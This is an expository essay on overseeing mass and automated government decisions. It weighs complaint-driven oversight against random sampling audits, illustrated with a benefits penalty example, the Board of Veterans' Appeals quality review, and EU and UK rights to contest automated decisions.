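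Suppose breaches are rated from 1 to 10 for seriousness, each rating is equally common, and a case is worth reviewing only if the breach is at least a 6. If a sentinel reports only breaches rated 8 or higher, the cases average 9, and the court should review them all. If the sentinel reports every breach, the average falls to 5.5, and a court that can't tell the cases apart without a review should review none of them, leaving even the most serious breaches uncorrected. In the model, the court's response declines more gradually because the burden of a review varies with how busy the court is, but the court still responds less often when a sentinel reports a larger number of minor breaches.

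Up to a point, the threat of an alarm makes the lower court comply more. But the higher court is sometimes too busy to act, so there are always some cases where the lower court cares enough about the outcome to risk an alarm. Alarms in those cases do not deter it, and they weaken the alarms that would have deterred it in other cases. Compliance therefore rises as the sentinel becomes more willing to complain, and then falls. Sentinels with extreme views are the most likely to complain so readily that compliance falls. But Beim and colleagues find that even a sentinel who shares all the higher court's preferences and costs will complain too often, because it decides after the lower court has ruled and considers only whether that ruling deserves a review. Judges seem to know that complaining too often weakens their complaints. Justice Harlan Stone wrote to a friend that if he wrote separately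 every time he disagreed with something in an opinion, "you and all my other friends would stop reading them".

On this reasoning, a charity that forwards every grievance about a penalty system will persuade an ombudsman less often than one that forwards only the ten worst. Being selective is probably wise when dealing with a court, where each ruling involves a separate judgment, but it is riskier when a program makes the decisions. A selective charity would not report a wrongful $40 penalty, because the breach is minor. Yet the same mistake in the program may have produced 20,000 such penalties, along with some much larger ones, and a charity that doesn't report small cases may never notice that they are all alike.

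### When only one kind of error makes a noise

Prendergast's overseer knows that complaints are one-sided and tries to compensate. Overseers who don't compensate will pass the bias on. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, examined overseers who rely on information from the media, interest groups and constituents. They argued that when this information is lopsided, the rules politicians use to control an agency become lopsided too, which makes regulation biased and inconsistent. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* makes a similar argument about overseers whose instruments are simple and whose information is coarse compared with the complexity of what they regulate.

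Suppose newspapers report every accident involving a machine that an inspector approved, but never report a safe machine that an inspector wrongly banned. A minister who disciplines inspectors after each scandal will discipline them only for approvals, so inspectors will soon ban any machine they have doubts about. In another industry, where manufacturers are well organised and accident victims are not, the minister may hear only about wrongful bans, and inspectors with the same evidence will approve nearly everything.

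The direction of the bias therefore depends on who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon suggest that American criminal justice was biased towards harshness. A lenient decision that led to a new crime made a dramatic news story, while the harm done by long sentences and aggressive policing seldom did. Politicians could avoid bad headlines by being tough, and they kept passing harsher laws between 1990 and 2010 even though crime was falling. The share of Americans in prison, on probation or on parole rose from about 8 per 1,000 in 1980 to nearly 25 per 1,000 in 2007. Cameron and Gordon think the pressure eased partly because mobile phone cameras began to supply evidence of police violence. They acknowledge that other things were changing at the same time, so this is an interpretation of the trend and not a test of their theory.

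That theory concerns voters, politicians and the sentinels between them, but much of it also applies to agencies. Cameron and Gordon compare a neutral sentinel, who reports what happened, with an election rival and with an activist who favours one policy whatever the facts. Voters who can't check what a sentinel says should believe only the neutral one. The rival will always say that the incumbent failed, and the activist will always praise the same policy, much as an association of civil engineers will predictably say that the country's bridges need repair. Because these messages would be the same whatever had happened, they carry no information. Cameron and Gordon conclude that people will often disregard alarms from interested parties unless they can verify the facts with almost no effort, which is why they emphasise fact-checking and investigative journalism.

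This is a stricter requirement than Lupia and McCubbins's, whose legislature can learn something from a liar if the penalty is large enough. However, it isn't enough to guarantee good decisions. Suppose an official's judgement is right with probability *q*. Let *a* be the chance that a rival will obtain proof if the official acts wrongly, and let *b* be the chance of proof if the official wrongly does nothing. Cameron and Gordon show that a less competent official who believes that acting is right will nevertheless do nothing if

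*a* / *b* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

An official who is right 70% of the time will therefore ignore their own judgement once mistaken action is more than about 2.3 times as likely to be discovered as mistaken inaction. The benefits official in the earlier example made the same calculation with a ratio of nine to one. Solid evidence doesn't remove the distortion and may even create it, because officials have little reason to fear an accusation that nobody can prove.

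One remedy is to let officials publicise their successes. If the sentinel is a rival, voters then hear the bad news from the rival and the good news from the incumbent, and the distortion disappears. If the sentinel is an activist, the distortion may persist, because an official who adopts the activist's favourite policy can rely on the activist to say nothing if it fails. The public then hears no alarm and may assume the policy succeeded.

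### Who gets a hearing

These models all begin with a sentinel who already knows what the agency did and can get an overseer's attention. In practice, finding out what an agency did and getting an overseer's attention take money and staff. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler studied lobbying over stricter limits on smog and soot, which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in late 1996 and President Clinton approved in June 1997. They interviewed nine industry lobbyists, who opposed the limits, and six lobbyists for health and environmental groups, who supported them. Each estimated how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House committee that oversaw the agency.

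Both sides mostly lobbied members who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists contacted these allies more than three times as often as undecided members and almost six times as often as opponents. Hall and Miler's explanation is that allies could use the lobbyists' free help to do more oversight. The lobbyists supplied data, made research understandable and drafted questions for hearings. One recalled "panic calls" from young congressional staff who needed something for their member to ask.

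The help seems to have made a difference. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical supporter of the limits would make about one argument for them with no contact from health and environmental lobbyists, and almost four after 30 contacts. An industry ally would go from about 2.5 arguments against the limits with no contact from industry lobbyists to about four after 30 contacts and about 12.5 after 80. Industry lobbyists had 30 or more contacts with nine members, while health and environmental lobbyists passed 30 with only one. Industry made about twice as many contacts in total. Campaign contributions had no detectable effect, so industry's advantage apparently came from the staff work it could afford to give away.

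In Lupia and McCubbins's model, this arrangement is better than it sounds, because a legislator has good reason to believe advice from a group with the same aims. But even if each legislator is well informed, the committee may still spend most of its effort on the problems of whoever can pay for the research. Hall and Miler warn that oversight may skew towards wealthy interests even if legislators' votes do not. They studied a single, unusually prominent dispute with active groups on both sides. The imbalance could easily be worse where only one side is organised.

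The problem may well be worse in the states. Seifter (2018), in *Further from the People?*, argues that state agencies now do much of the governing that affects people's daily lives, but attract far less outside scrutiny than federal agencies. State agencies are generally less transparent, and fewer journalists cover state government than in the past. At the state level, groups that represent the general public are also weaker and poorer than business groups. Seifter thinks state administration is frequently further from the people than federal administration, even though people often describe state government as closer.

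Seifter presents this lack of scrutiny as a contributing factor in some serious failures, while allowing that states vary a good deal. State agencies left several communities, most famously Flint, Michigan, with unsafe drinking water, and failed to carry out required inspections of gas pipelines, with disastrous results. This still suggests that fire alarms work best where they are least needed. A federal rule on soot has lobbyists, scientists and reporters on both sides before it takes effect, while a state agency that suspends licences or recovers overpaid benefits may have nobody following it except the people who receive its letters.

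### One person and one penalty

One of those people might be a seasonal worker who complains to a legislator about a $400 automated penalty for failing to report income. The worker says the program treated one good month as typical. The legislator can use Lupia and McCubbins's conditions to decide how much to believe.

The worker faces some penalty for lying, since making false statements to a benefits agency is usually an offence. But the worker is unlikely to contact the legislator again, and so lacks the lobbyist's strongest reason to be honest. Bawn argues more generally that unorganised interests have no reputation to worry about.

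Shared preferences help the legislator even less. The worker wants the penalty cancelled either way, while the legislator wants it cancelled only if it was wrong, so how often they want the same thing depends on how often the program makes mistakes. A legislator will therefore believe the worker only if they already distrust the program. This is circular, because the legislator was hoping to learn from the complaint whether to trust the program.

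Complaining takes time, but a complaint still reveals little about whether the official made an error. If it again takes $60 worth of time, a worker who stands to save $400 will complain only if the chance of success is above 15%. A guilty worker who thinks a false complaint has a 20% chance of working will therefore complain too. Prendergast adds that if complaining is too easy, everyone who has been refused something will complain, and complaints will no longer indicate an error.

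Automation removes a signal from the agency that Lupia and McCubbins relied on. They reasoned that agencies have limited staff and money, so when an agency acts, it shows that it thought the action was worth the resources. A caseworker who spends two days assembling a case against someone presumably believes the case is good. But a program can send the same accusation to a million people for little more than the cost of postage, so a legislator can infer almost nothing from the fact that the agency sent it.

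Verification is the most promising remedy. The worker has payslips, which anyone can compare with the figure in the penalty letter in a few minutes. If the legislator's staff did this for nine complaints in ten, a false complaint would have at most a one in ten chance of saving $400. It would therefore be worth at most $40, less than the $60 of time it takes to complain, so a worker would lose by lying even if nobody punished it. Payslips are also the kind of evidence Cameron and Gordon have in mind, because nobody needs to trust the worker to believe them.

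But with payslips, the worker can prove only that this one penalty was wrong. To show that the program misreads everyone whose income varies, somebody would have to see the rule it applies or compare a large number of letters. On a question like air quality, a rival group might do that work to win the argument, but nobody else has a stake in the worker's $400. The agency has the rule and all the letters, but the worker's complaint is against the agency.

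## The case for auditing a sample of decisions

The agency that sent the seasonal worker's $400 penalty could draw a few thousand of its letters at random, check each against the recipient's records, and see how often the program makes mistakes and what the mistakes have in common. This is police-patrol oversight, which McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid because most of the acts legislators examined would have hurt nobody. That objection is weaker when paid auditors examine the files, and files without mistakes are also useful for measuring the error rate.

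### Mashaw's argument

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made the best-known case for auditing mass decisions in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of how the US Social Security Administration handles disability claims. Mashaw argued that quality control can correct the system that decides claims, while an appeal corrects a single case. Under quality control, an agency regularly checks a sample of its own decisions, looks for the causes of errors, and changes its rules, training or staffing to remove them.

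Mashaw had been working towards this view since the early 1970s, when American courts were responding to unfair welfare decisions by giving claimants more rights to a hearing. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) recounts his objection that a hearing helps claimants who are assertive, understand the programme and can present evidence, or who know somebody who can. Mashaw thought few welfare claimants fitted that description. He wanted agencies to set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, audit their own performance against them, and step in where errors recurred. This would make finding mistakes the agency's job instead of the claimant's. Marcus and colleagues want American courts to take on a similar duty in debt and eviction cases, where defendants seldom have lawyers.

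Mashaw also preferred studying a random sample of decisions to studying appeals, and Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) summarise and largely endorse his reasons in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*. He called appeals "mysteriously selective". Claimants who wrongly win do not appeal, and many who wrongly lose lack the money or help to do so, so an agency that studies only its appeals gets a distorted picture of its work. A random sample avoids this distortion and helps staff to separate isolated slips from errors with a common cause. Mashaw even saw a drawback in reviewing every decision, because an agency that corrects each error as it comes up has less reason to look for the cause.

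The Social Security Administration's later experience supports his view of appeals. By the early 2000s, according to Ho and colleagues, the agency had learned that its judges' decisions were repeatedly sent back on appeal for much the same reasons, and that sending them back had not significantly changed the judges' behaviour.

Greenberg (1984), an administrative law judge who heard disability appeals, called the book "a dangerous work" in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*. He thought Mashaw was relying on managers to make a badly drafted law work, and was willing to weaken independent judges to help them. Mashaw had written that lawyers who concentrate on hearings and courts have a "sure instinct for the capillary", because appeals touched so few cases. Greenberg replied that more than 800 judges were by then struggling with 320,000 requests for hearings. He also argued that appeals could guide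 the whole system if the agency published its appeal decisions as precedents that officials had to follow.

Greenberg's proposal makes more sense for software than it did for a workforce of disability examiners. Caputo (2026) points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when a court orders a correction to an algorithm, it changes every case the algorithm handles afterwards. But a court may never issue that order, because the agency can refund the worker's $400 without conceding anything about the program, which leaves the court with nothing to decide.

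### What 3,000 files can show

Suppose an agency's decisions have an error rate of 2%, though nobody knows it yet, and auditors examine 3,000 files drawn at random. They should find about 60 errors. Chance will push the number up or down a little. If *e* is the error rate and *n* is the number of files, the sample's rate will fall within the following distance of the true one about 95 times in 100:

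1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) / *n*)

With *e* at 0.02 and *n* at 3,000, the margin of error is 0.005, or half a percentage point. Auditors who find 60 errors can therefore report that the error rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%.

The number of decisions the agency made does not appear in the formula, because each file the auditors draw has a 2% chance of being wrong however many files they leave behind. With only a hundred thousand decisions, a small correction would narrow the margin from 0.50 to 0.49 of a percentage point, and with a hundred million the correction vanishes. At an hour a file, the audit would take two people most of a year in either case, so automation hardly affects the work needed to measure the error rate, even though it makes checking every decision hopeless.

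A sample of penalties contains only people the program penalised, so to measure wrongful leniency, auditors must also sample cases the program cleared.

Across a hundred million decisions, a margin of half a percentage point also amounts to 500,000 people. The sample can show that a system needs repair, but it identifies only about 60 of the people wronged, and somebody then has to search the records for the others.

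Rare faults are a more serious problem. Suppose a program makes ten million decisions and mishandles an unusual kind of case, wrongly penalising 500 people. That is one decision in 20,000. The chance that at least one of the 500 appears among 3,000 random files is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^3,000 ≈ 14%

Even if one of these cases does appear in the sample, it will probably look like an isolated slip. The chance of drawing two or more, which might suggest a pattern, is about 1%. The auditors would have to examine about 60,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The fault would also barely change the overall error rate, since 500 cases add only 0.005 of a percentage point, so an agency could truthfully report an excellent error rate while the program was ruining several hundred people.

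Complaints may work better here. If 5% of the 500 complain, the agency will receive 25 letters about a fault that most samples would miss, although someone still has to notice that the letters are alike. A sample is more likely to catch a common fault that costs each person very little. If a program wrongly adds $15 to one bill in fifty, hardly anyone will take the time to object, but a sample of 3,000 files will contain about 60 examples.

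### Roads and clinics

The economist Benjamin Olken compared audits with monitoring by local people in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely examine theirs. Olken separately tried to involve more villagers. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it handed out both invitations and anonymous comment forms.

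Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what materials the builders had used, and the team surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road should have cost. The missing money was the difference between what the village claimed to have spent and this estimate. It fell by about eight percentage points when an audit was certain. Encouraging villagers to take part had little effect on average.

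The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A villager who gets less than the recorded wage loses their own money, but the whole village shares the loss from thin gravel, so each villager can leave it to others to object. This is the free-rider problem again. The comment forms helped only when schools, rather than village officials, distributed them.

So top-down audits can work even where corruption is common. The experiment is less direct evidence for auditing a sample, because Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100%, and officials who faced a one-in-3,000 chance might not have changed their behavior. The audits also worked by deterrence, though officials who expected one gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Deterrence has no effect on a program that misreads payslips, so an audit can improve the program only if the auditors find the fault and somebody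 fixes it.

The evidence for community monitoring was once much stronger. In 2009 Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported on an experiment at 50 Ugandan clinics, in which residents learned how their clinic was performing and agreed a plan for improvement with its staff. Deaths among children under five fell by about a third compared with other communities. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a very similar programme at 376 health centres, following more than 14,000 households. The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction improved modestly, but people did not use the clinics more and child mortality did not fall. The researchers also found no evidence that monitoring by residents had caused the improvement in treatment.

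They did not compare residents with auditors, so their results do not show that an audit would have worked better. They also studied people acting for a whole community, who have less reason to persist than someone disputing their own penalty. But the results make it harder to believe that people will start overseeing a public service once somebody tells them how badly it is doing.

### Quality review for veterans

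The closest test of Mashaw's idea comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where about 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, mostly about disability payments. For nearly 15 years the Board randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft opinions for "quality review". Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts, and if they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct it before the Board issued the decision. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that failed on further appeal.

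Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the ones it didn't choose formed a control group. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases. If the attorneys were catching errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above should have sent fewer of them back. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

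For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. But Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error, nearly three-quarters of those decisions came back to the Board. This is not an error rate for all decisions, since veterans presumably appealed the weakest ones, but careful reviewers would probably have caught more of them. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, says the Board increased its output by 62%, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. Because reported accuracy barely changed when the workload rose that much, it may not have been measuring the quality of the work.

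Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the quality review office, so he was in a good position to judge.

The study is strong evidence against quality review as a way of correcting individual cases, but its implications for Mashaw are less clear. He was interested in general improvement, which the study would have missed because it compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones from the same institution. If judges had learned from the memoranda to write better opinions in general, both groups would have improved. There is little sign that this happened, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that the Board, which now checks a random sample of drafts every month, had not fully assessed the underlying causes of its common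 errors. An agency that samples decisions without assessing those causes can measure its performance and correct some drafts, but the errors continue.

Unlike appeals, the sample showed how common errors were in the cases veterans did not appeal. Ho and colleagues note in their report on quality assurance that the error rate in these cases was about the same as in the caseload overall.

### How an audit goes wrong

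The Board's reviewers deferred so heavily to the judges that many mistakes did not count as errors. Ho and colleagues argue that this was probably deliberate, because the Board could not easily both look for errors and meet its accuracy target. Leniency can greatly inflate the published accuracy figure. If a fifth of decisions are wrong and reviewers overlook three in every four errors, they will report 95% accuracy. Reading more files would only make the wrong figure more precise. Reviewers can also be too strict, and replace the official's judgement with their own in cases where reasonable people might differ.

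Many cases may have no agreed right answer. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that equally competent officials could, in many cases, reach different decisions on the same evidence. Greenberg gives similar evidence for Social Security, where some disability judges awarded benefits in 10% of the cases that came to them after a refusal and others in 90%. Unless the judges were getting very different cases, an auditor had no agreed right answer to compare their decisions with.

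Small disagreements about which decisions are wrong matter a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and auditors miss a fifth of the wrong decisions but also fault 3% of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of about 4.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the "errors" they list will be correct decisions. Having two auditors examine the same files separately would at least show how often they disagree. Disagreement is less of a worry when a penalty depends on whether a figure matches a payslip than when the law tells the agency to act "where reasonable", even if a program applies that rule with perfect consistency.

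Ho and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing auditors. Reviewers from the office that makes the decisions understand the work but have friends and careers there, while outsiders are more independent but know less, and officials may not trust what they say. The Board's reviewers worked for an agency whose reported accuracy affected its funding. Ames told Stanford News that talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

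Overseers can also bias an audit in the other direction, towards refusing claims. In the early 1980s Congress ordered a review of disability judges who often awarded benefits that officials had refused. In 1984 a federal court criticised the Social Security Administration for an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", and suggested that the agency was using its quality review to reduce awards and not necessarily to improve decisions. Prendergast's official, who wants above all to avoid an investigation, would refuse more claims if the audit examined only generous decisions.

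### Auditing the program

Many governments have tried to manage automated decisions by requiring a person to check each one. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies worldwide and found that they rely on people to judge when a computer's answer is wrong, which most people can't do reliably. People tend to accept wrong answers and override correct ones. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and explaining how the computer reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more.

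An auditor who opens a file with the program's conclusion at the top may also simply agree with it. Green mentions experiments in which people did better if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's, and auditors could easily work in that order. It would take longer, but an auditor who has already seen the answer may overstate accuracy in much the same way as the Board's audit did.

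Green has little faith in fire alarms either. A right to human review relies on people to ask for it after they have been harmed, and many lack the means or don't know that they can. He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it is accurate and that staff can supervise it as the agency says they will. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the city council votes on surveillance technology after a public meeting. Monitoring would continue after adoption.

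This puts much of the patrolling before the first decision, when mistakes are easiest to fix. It also lets people object that a system is unjust no matter how accurate it is, which is Green's view of police facial recognition. No sample of decisions could settle that objection. But approval in advance depends on tests, which can miss a fault that affects one case in 20,000 as easily as an audit can.

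Caputo is more hopeful about what technology can do for overseers. Legislators' staff could use plain English to ask an AI system that had processed an agency's whole record which assumptions led to a conclusion or what alternatives the agency had considered. Caputo expects this to reduce Congress's reliance on fire alarms, since legislators would no longer have to wait for an interest group to discover a problem. He accepts that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

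Caputo proposes that courts adopt "deference to audit". American judges have often deferred to agencies because the agencies were experts. Under his proposal, they would instead presume that the technical side of an automated decision was reasonable if the agency had tested the system to a set standard and an independent body had verified this. The agency would keep a dossier of the system's purpose, data, measured error rates, known weaknesses and changes. People could still win a challenge by pointing to a specific flaw, and they could use the dossier to look for one.

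This is mainly an audit of the system rather than of a sample of its decisions, but the two complement each other. With the record of changes, for instance, no one could use a sample drawn in March to defend a program that the agency altered in April. The breakdown of error rates by type of case would reveal some faults that an overall rate hides.

Caputo's argument depends on the claim that, with AI, the work of checking government could grow more slowly than the complexity of what government does, because auditors can reuse a good test on many systems and cases. He calls this claim falsifiable and says his proposal fails if the work grows in step with complexity. Random sampling already keeps the work of measuring an error rate from growing with the number of decisions. AI could make more difference in finding rare faults, because an AI tool can read all ten million files.

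The tool would not need to be perfect. Suppose it catches 95% of the 500 wrongful penalties in the earlier example and mistakenly flags one in a thousand of the other decisions. It would flag about 10,500 files, of which 475 would be wrongful penalties. Human auditors who draw 3,000 of the flagged files at random would see about 136 of those penalties, whereas a sample of the same size from all ten million decisions would probably contain none. The calculation fails if the tool fails to detect the same errors as the program, which is quite possible if the same company built both.

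If a favourable audit protects an agency in court, the agency also has a new reason to want a lenient auditor. Caputo acknowledges that internal audit units may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. He would add outside checks by the GAO and agencies' inspectors general, and a central body for the systems that matter most. Experience at the Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests that these outsiders should set the standard for what counts as an error, not just confirm that an audit took place.

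### Letting complaints choose the files

Overseers can use complaints to decide where to sample, even though complaints are a poor guide to how common errors are. Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies search their appeals for anomalies, such as an issue or a pattern of facts that produces more than its share of appeals. Agencies would then use stratified sampling, dividing the cases into groups and drawing extra files from the suspect groups. The Social Security Administration's appeals body already draws some of its sample at random and some according to the issues and facts of the case.

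Suppose the program that makes ten million decisions receives 400 complaints in a month, and 25 of them come from seasonal workers. If seasonal workers account for 50,000 of the decisions, or one in 200, the agency would expect about two complaints from them by chance. The excess is a reason to check for a fault, but not proof of one, since the workers may belong to a union that is good at helping people complain.

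The auditors could then take 300 of their 3,000 files from the seasonal workers, drawing them at random from all 50,000 and not just from those who complained. If the fault that wrongly penalised 500 people lies in this group, it affects one file in a hundred, and this change would raise the chance of drawing at least one affected file from 14% to 95%. The auditors would draw the other 2,700 files from everybody, as before. Their margin of error for the overall rate would widen only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53 of a percentage point.

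They would have to keep the two samples apart when calculating the overall rate, or the errors in the suspect group would inflate it. Once they understood the fault, they could stop sampling and search all 50,000 records for it, so that the agency could refund people who had never complained. This is the method's biggest improvement on an ordinary appeal, because the agency can take the clue from the worker with the payslips and make the comparison that the worker couldn't.

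Ho and colleagues warn that oversampling one kind of claim may concentrate reviews on one sex or ethnic group, and that officials who know which cases reviewers target may take less care over the rest. The Social Security appeals body also avoids selecting cases by judge or office, and American law protects the judges' independence. A program needs no such protection, so auditors can sort its decisions by software version, data source or the company that supplied the code.

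Another risk in an enforcement system is that an audit prompted by complaints will also uncover wrongful leniency. If seasonal workers learn that a complaint can lead to new penalties for their colleagues, they may stop complaining. An agency that wants the clues complaints provide might have to promise not to reopen old cases to the complainants' disadvantage, and accept the lost money.

The 2,700 general files protect people who do not complain, but an agency under pressure to save money may be tempted to drop them because they turn up so few errors. Even if the agency keeps them, they offer little protection. If the 500 wronged people belong to a group that never complains, nothing will direct the auditors to them, and the general sample has about a 13% chance of including any of them.

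## The case for making complaint easier

If 500 wronged people never complain, a random audit will probably miss them too. One response is to find out why they don't complain and remove the reasons. On this view, fire alarms fail at scale because their designers made them hard to use, and better designs would bring in many of the missing complaints.

### What a complaint demands

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, developed a way to describe these difficulties. An administrative burden is whatever makes dealing with the state onerous, and they divided it into three kinds of cost, which Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, define roughly as follows:

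- **Learning costs:** finding out that a public service exists and what it requires.
- **Compliance costs:** the time and effort spent on paperwork and other bureaucratic demands.
- **Psychological costs:** the emotional toll of dealing with the state, such as stress or shame.

The idea comes mainly from research on people claiming benefits, but it fits complaints well. In the earlier example, challenging a $400 penalty had an expected gain of $100 and took $60 worth of time. If the seasonal worker would also pay $50 to avoid the dread of arguing with the agency, the total cost of $110 exceeds the expected gain, and they don't complain. A clearer letter that saved them an hour would be enough to make complaining worthwhile.

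Learning costs can stop people from complaining before they even weigh whether to, because someone who assumes the computer is right doesn't know there is anything to gain. Compliance costs stop people who know the agency wronged them but can't get the evidence, such as a payslip from an employer that has closed. Psychological costs may stop someone who has the evidence but can't face opening another official letter.

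Complaining is harder for some people than for others. An accountant may understand a penalty letter in five minutes, while someone who reads the language poorly may need a day and a neighbour's help. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* that administrative burdens are both a source and a consequence of inequality. They trace these burdens to laws, organisational rules and everyday practice, all of which governments can change. But an agency that would have to refund the penalties has little reason to make complaining easier.

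### Letters that give reasons

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron proposed an early set of reforms in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Computer systems in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without warning. Others had lost court cases by default because a computer had wrongly identified them as parents who owed child support and nobody had told them about the debt.

In Colorado, programmers altered more than 900 rules while translating them into code for the state's benefits system. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in the state who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps. The software prompts the caseworker to enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required, and then classifies her as not homeless. She would need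 to make a different complaint depending on whether the caseworker misrecorded her stay, a programmer excluded everyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging counted against her, but she can't tell which happened. Citron adds that the question might humiliate a claimant into leaving the benefits programme.

Citron wanted every such system to keep an audit trail that recorded the facts it used, who entered them, and which rule it applied at each step. An agency could then give real reasons in its letters. The seasonal worker's letter might say that the program assumed every other month's income was the same as July's $2,600. The worker would see the mistake at once and know which payslips to send, which would reduce both learning and compliance costs. Audit trails take money to build but add little to the cost of each decision. Citron thought they should be compulsory, because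 contractors might otherwise leave them out to save money. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also describes missing audit trails as a reason people found such decisions hard to challenge.

A clear letter does little good if the hearing officer simply trusts the computer's output. Citron therefore proposed training hearing officers to expect computer errors and requiring them to explain in detail how far they had relied on the system's output. In Downs's terms, these measures raise the complainant's chance of success, *p*, while a better letter reduces the effort, *C*.

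Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people need more than reasons to challenge a decision. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 knows why they lost but can't check the score. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, gets a reason but no evidence, has evidence but nowhere to take it, faces a reviewer with no clear standards, or wins and gets no correction. Laws that require explanations address only the first of these failures.

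Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries. In the resolved cases, people who never got access to evidence won 1 of 11, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. The real effect of access is probably much smaller than this gap suggests. Stewart warns of strong selection effects, and the search deliberately included regulators' settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, most of which would count as successes. Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with a good case. The most useful cases may be six against online platforms, in which plaintiffs had full access to evidence but lost because American law protected the platforms from liability.

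Stewart's remedy is to let people test the system without seeing the code, by changing the inputs and checking whether the result changes. The seasonal worker could enter each month's actual income and see the penalty disappear. That would be evidence of the program's rule, which payslips alone can't provide. But a dishonest claimant could use the same test to find out which false answers avoid a penalty. In high-risk areas, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives, which might limit this abuse.

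### The right to contest in late 2026

A person who understands the mistake still needs someone who is required to consider their complaint. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to challenge decisions made by AI, in addition to audits and other regulation of whole systems. Such a right can be a rule that fixes details such as deadlines in advance, or a standard that somebody interprets later. They also distinguish rights that focus on procedure from those that give people substantive grounds for winning. For a $60 penalty, a simple rule is probably better, because few people will research what a "reasonable opportunity" to object means.

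*Challenging the Machine*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, explains that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process already entitles people to understandable notice of a wide range of government decisions and an opportunity to contest them. The guarantee does not generally bind private companies.

European law is more explicit about computers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the decision rests on a contract or the person's consent, they can demand human intervention and contest the result. If a statute authorises the decision, as it usually does for public penalties, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute. The article doesn't apply if an official makes a genuine decision with the computer's help.

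Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those assisted decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them. The article applies to most systems the Act lists as high-risk, which include those public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. It provides an explanation but not an appeal, so it addresses only the first of Stewart's five failures. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the EU to link explanations to enforcement and redress.

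Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The Act will not apply to systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act might never cover the seasonal worker's program, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules people wrote.

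In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 and lets organisations make most significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. In exchange, they must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act also requires organisations to make it easier to complain about misuse of personal data, such as by providing an electronic form. This reduces compliance costs, but people still have to suspect that something went wrong before they complain.

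### Suspending the penalty

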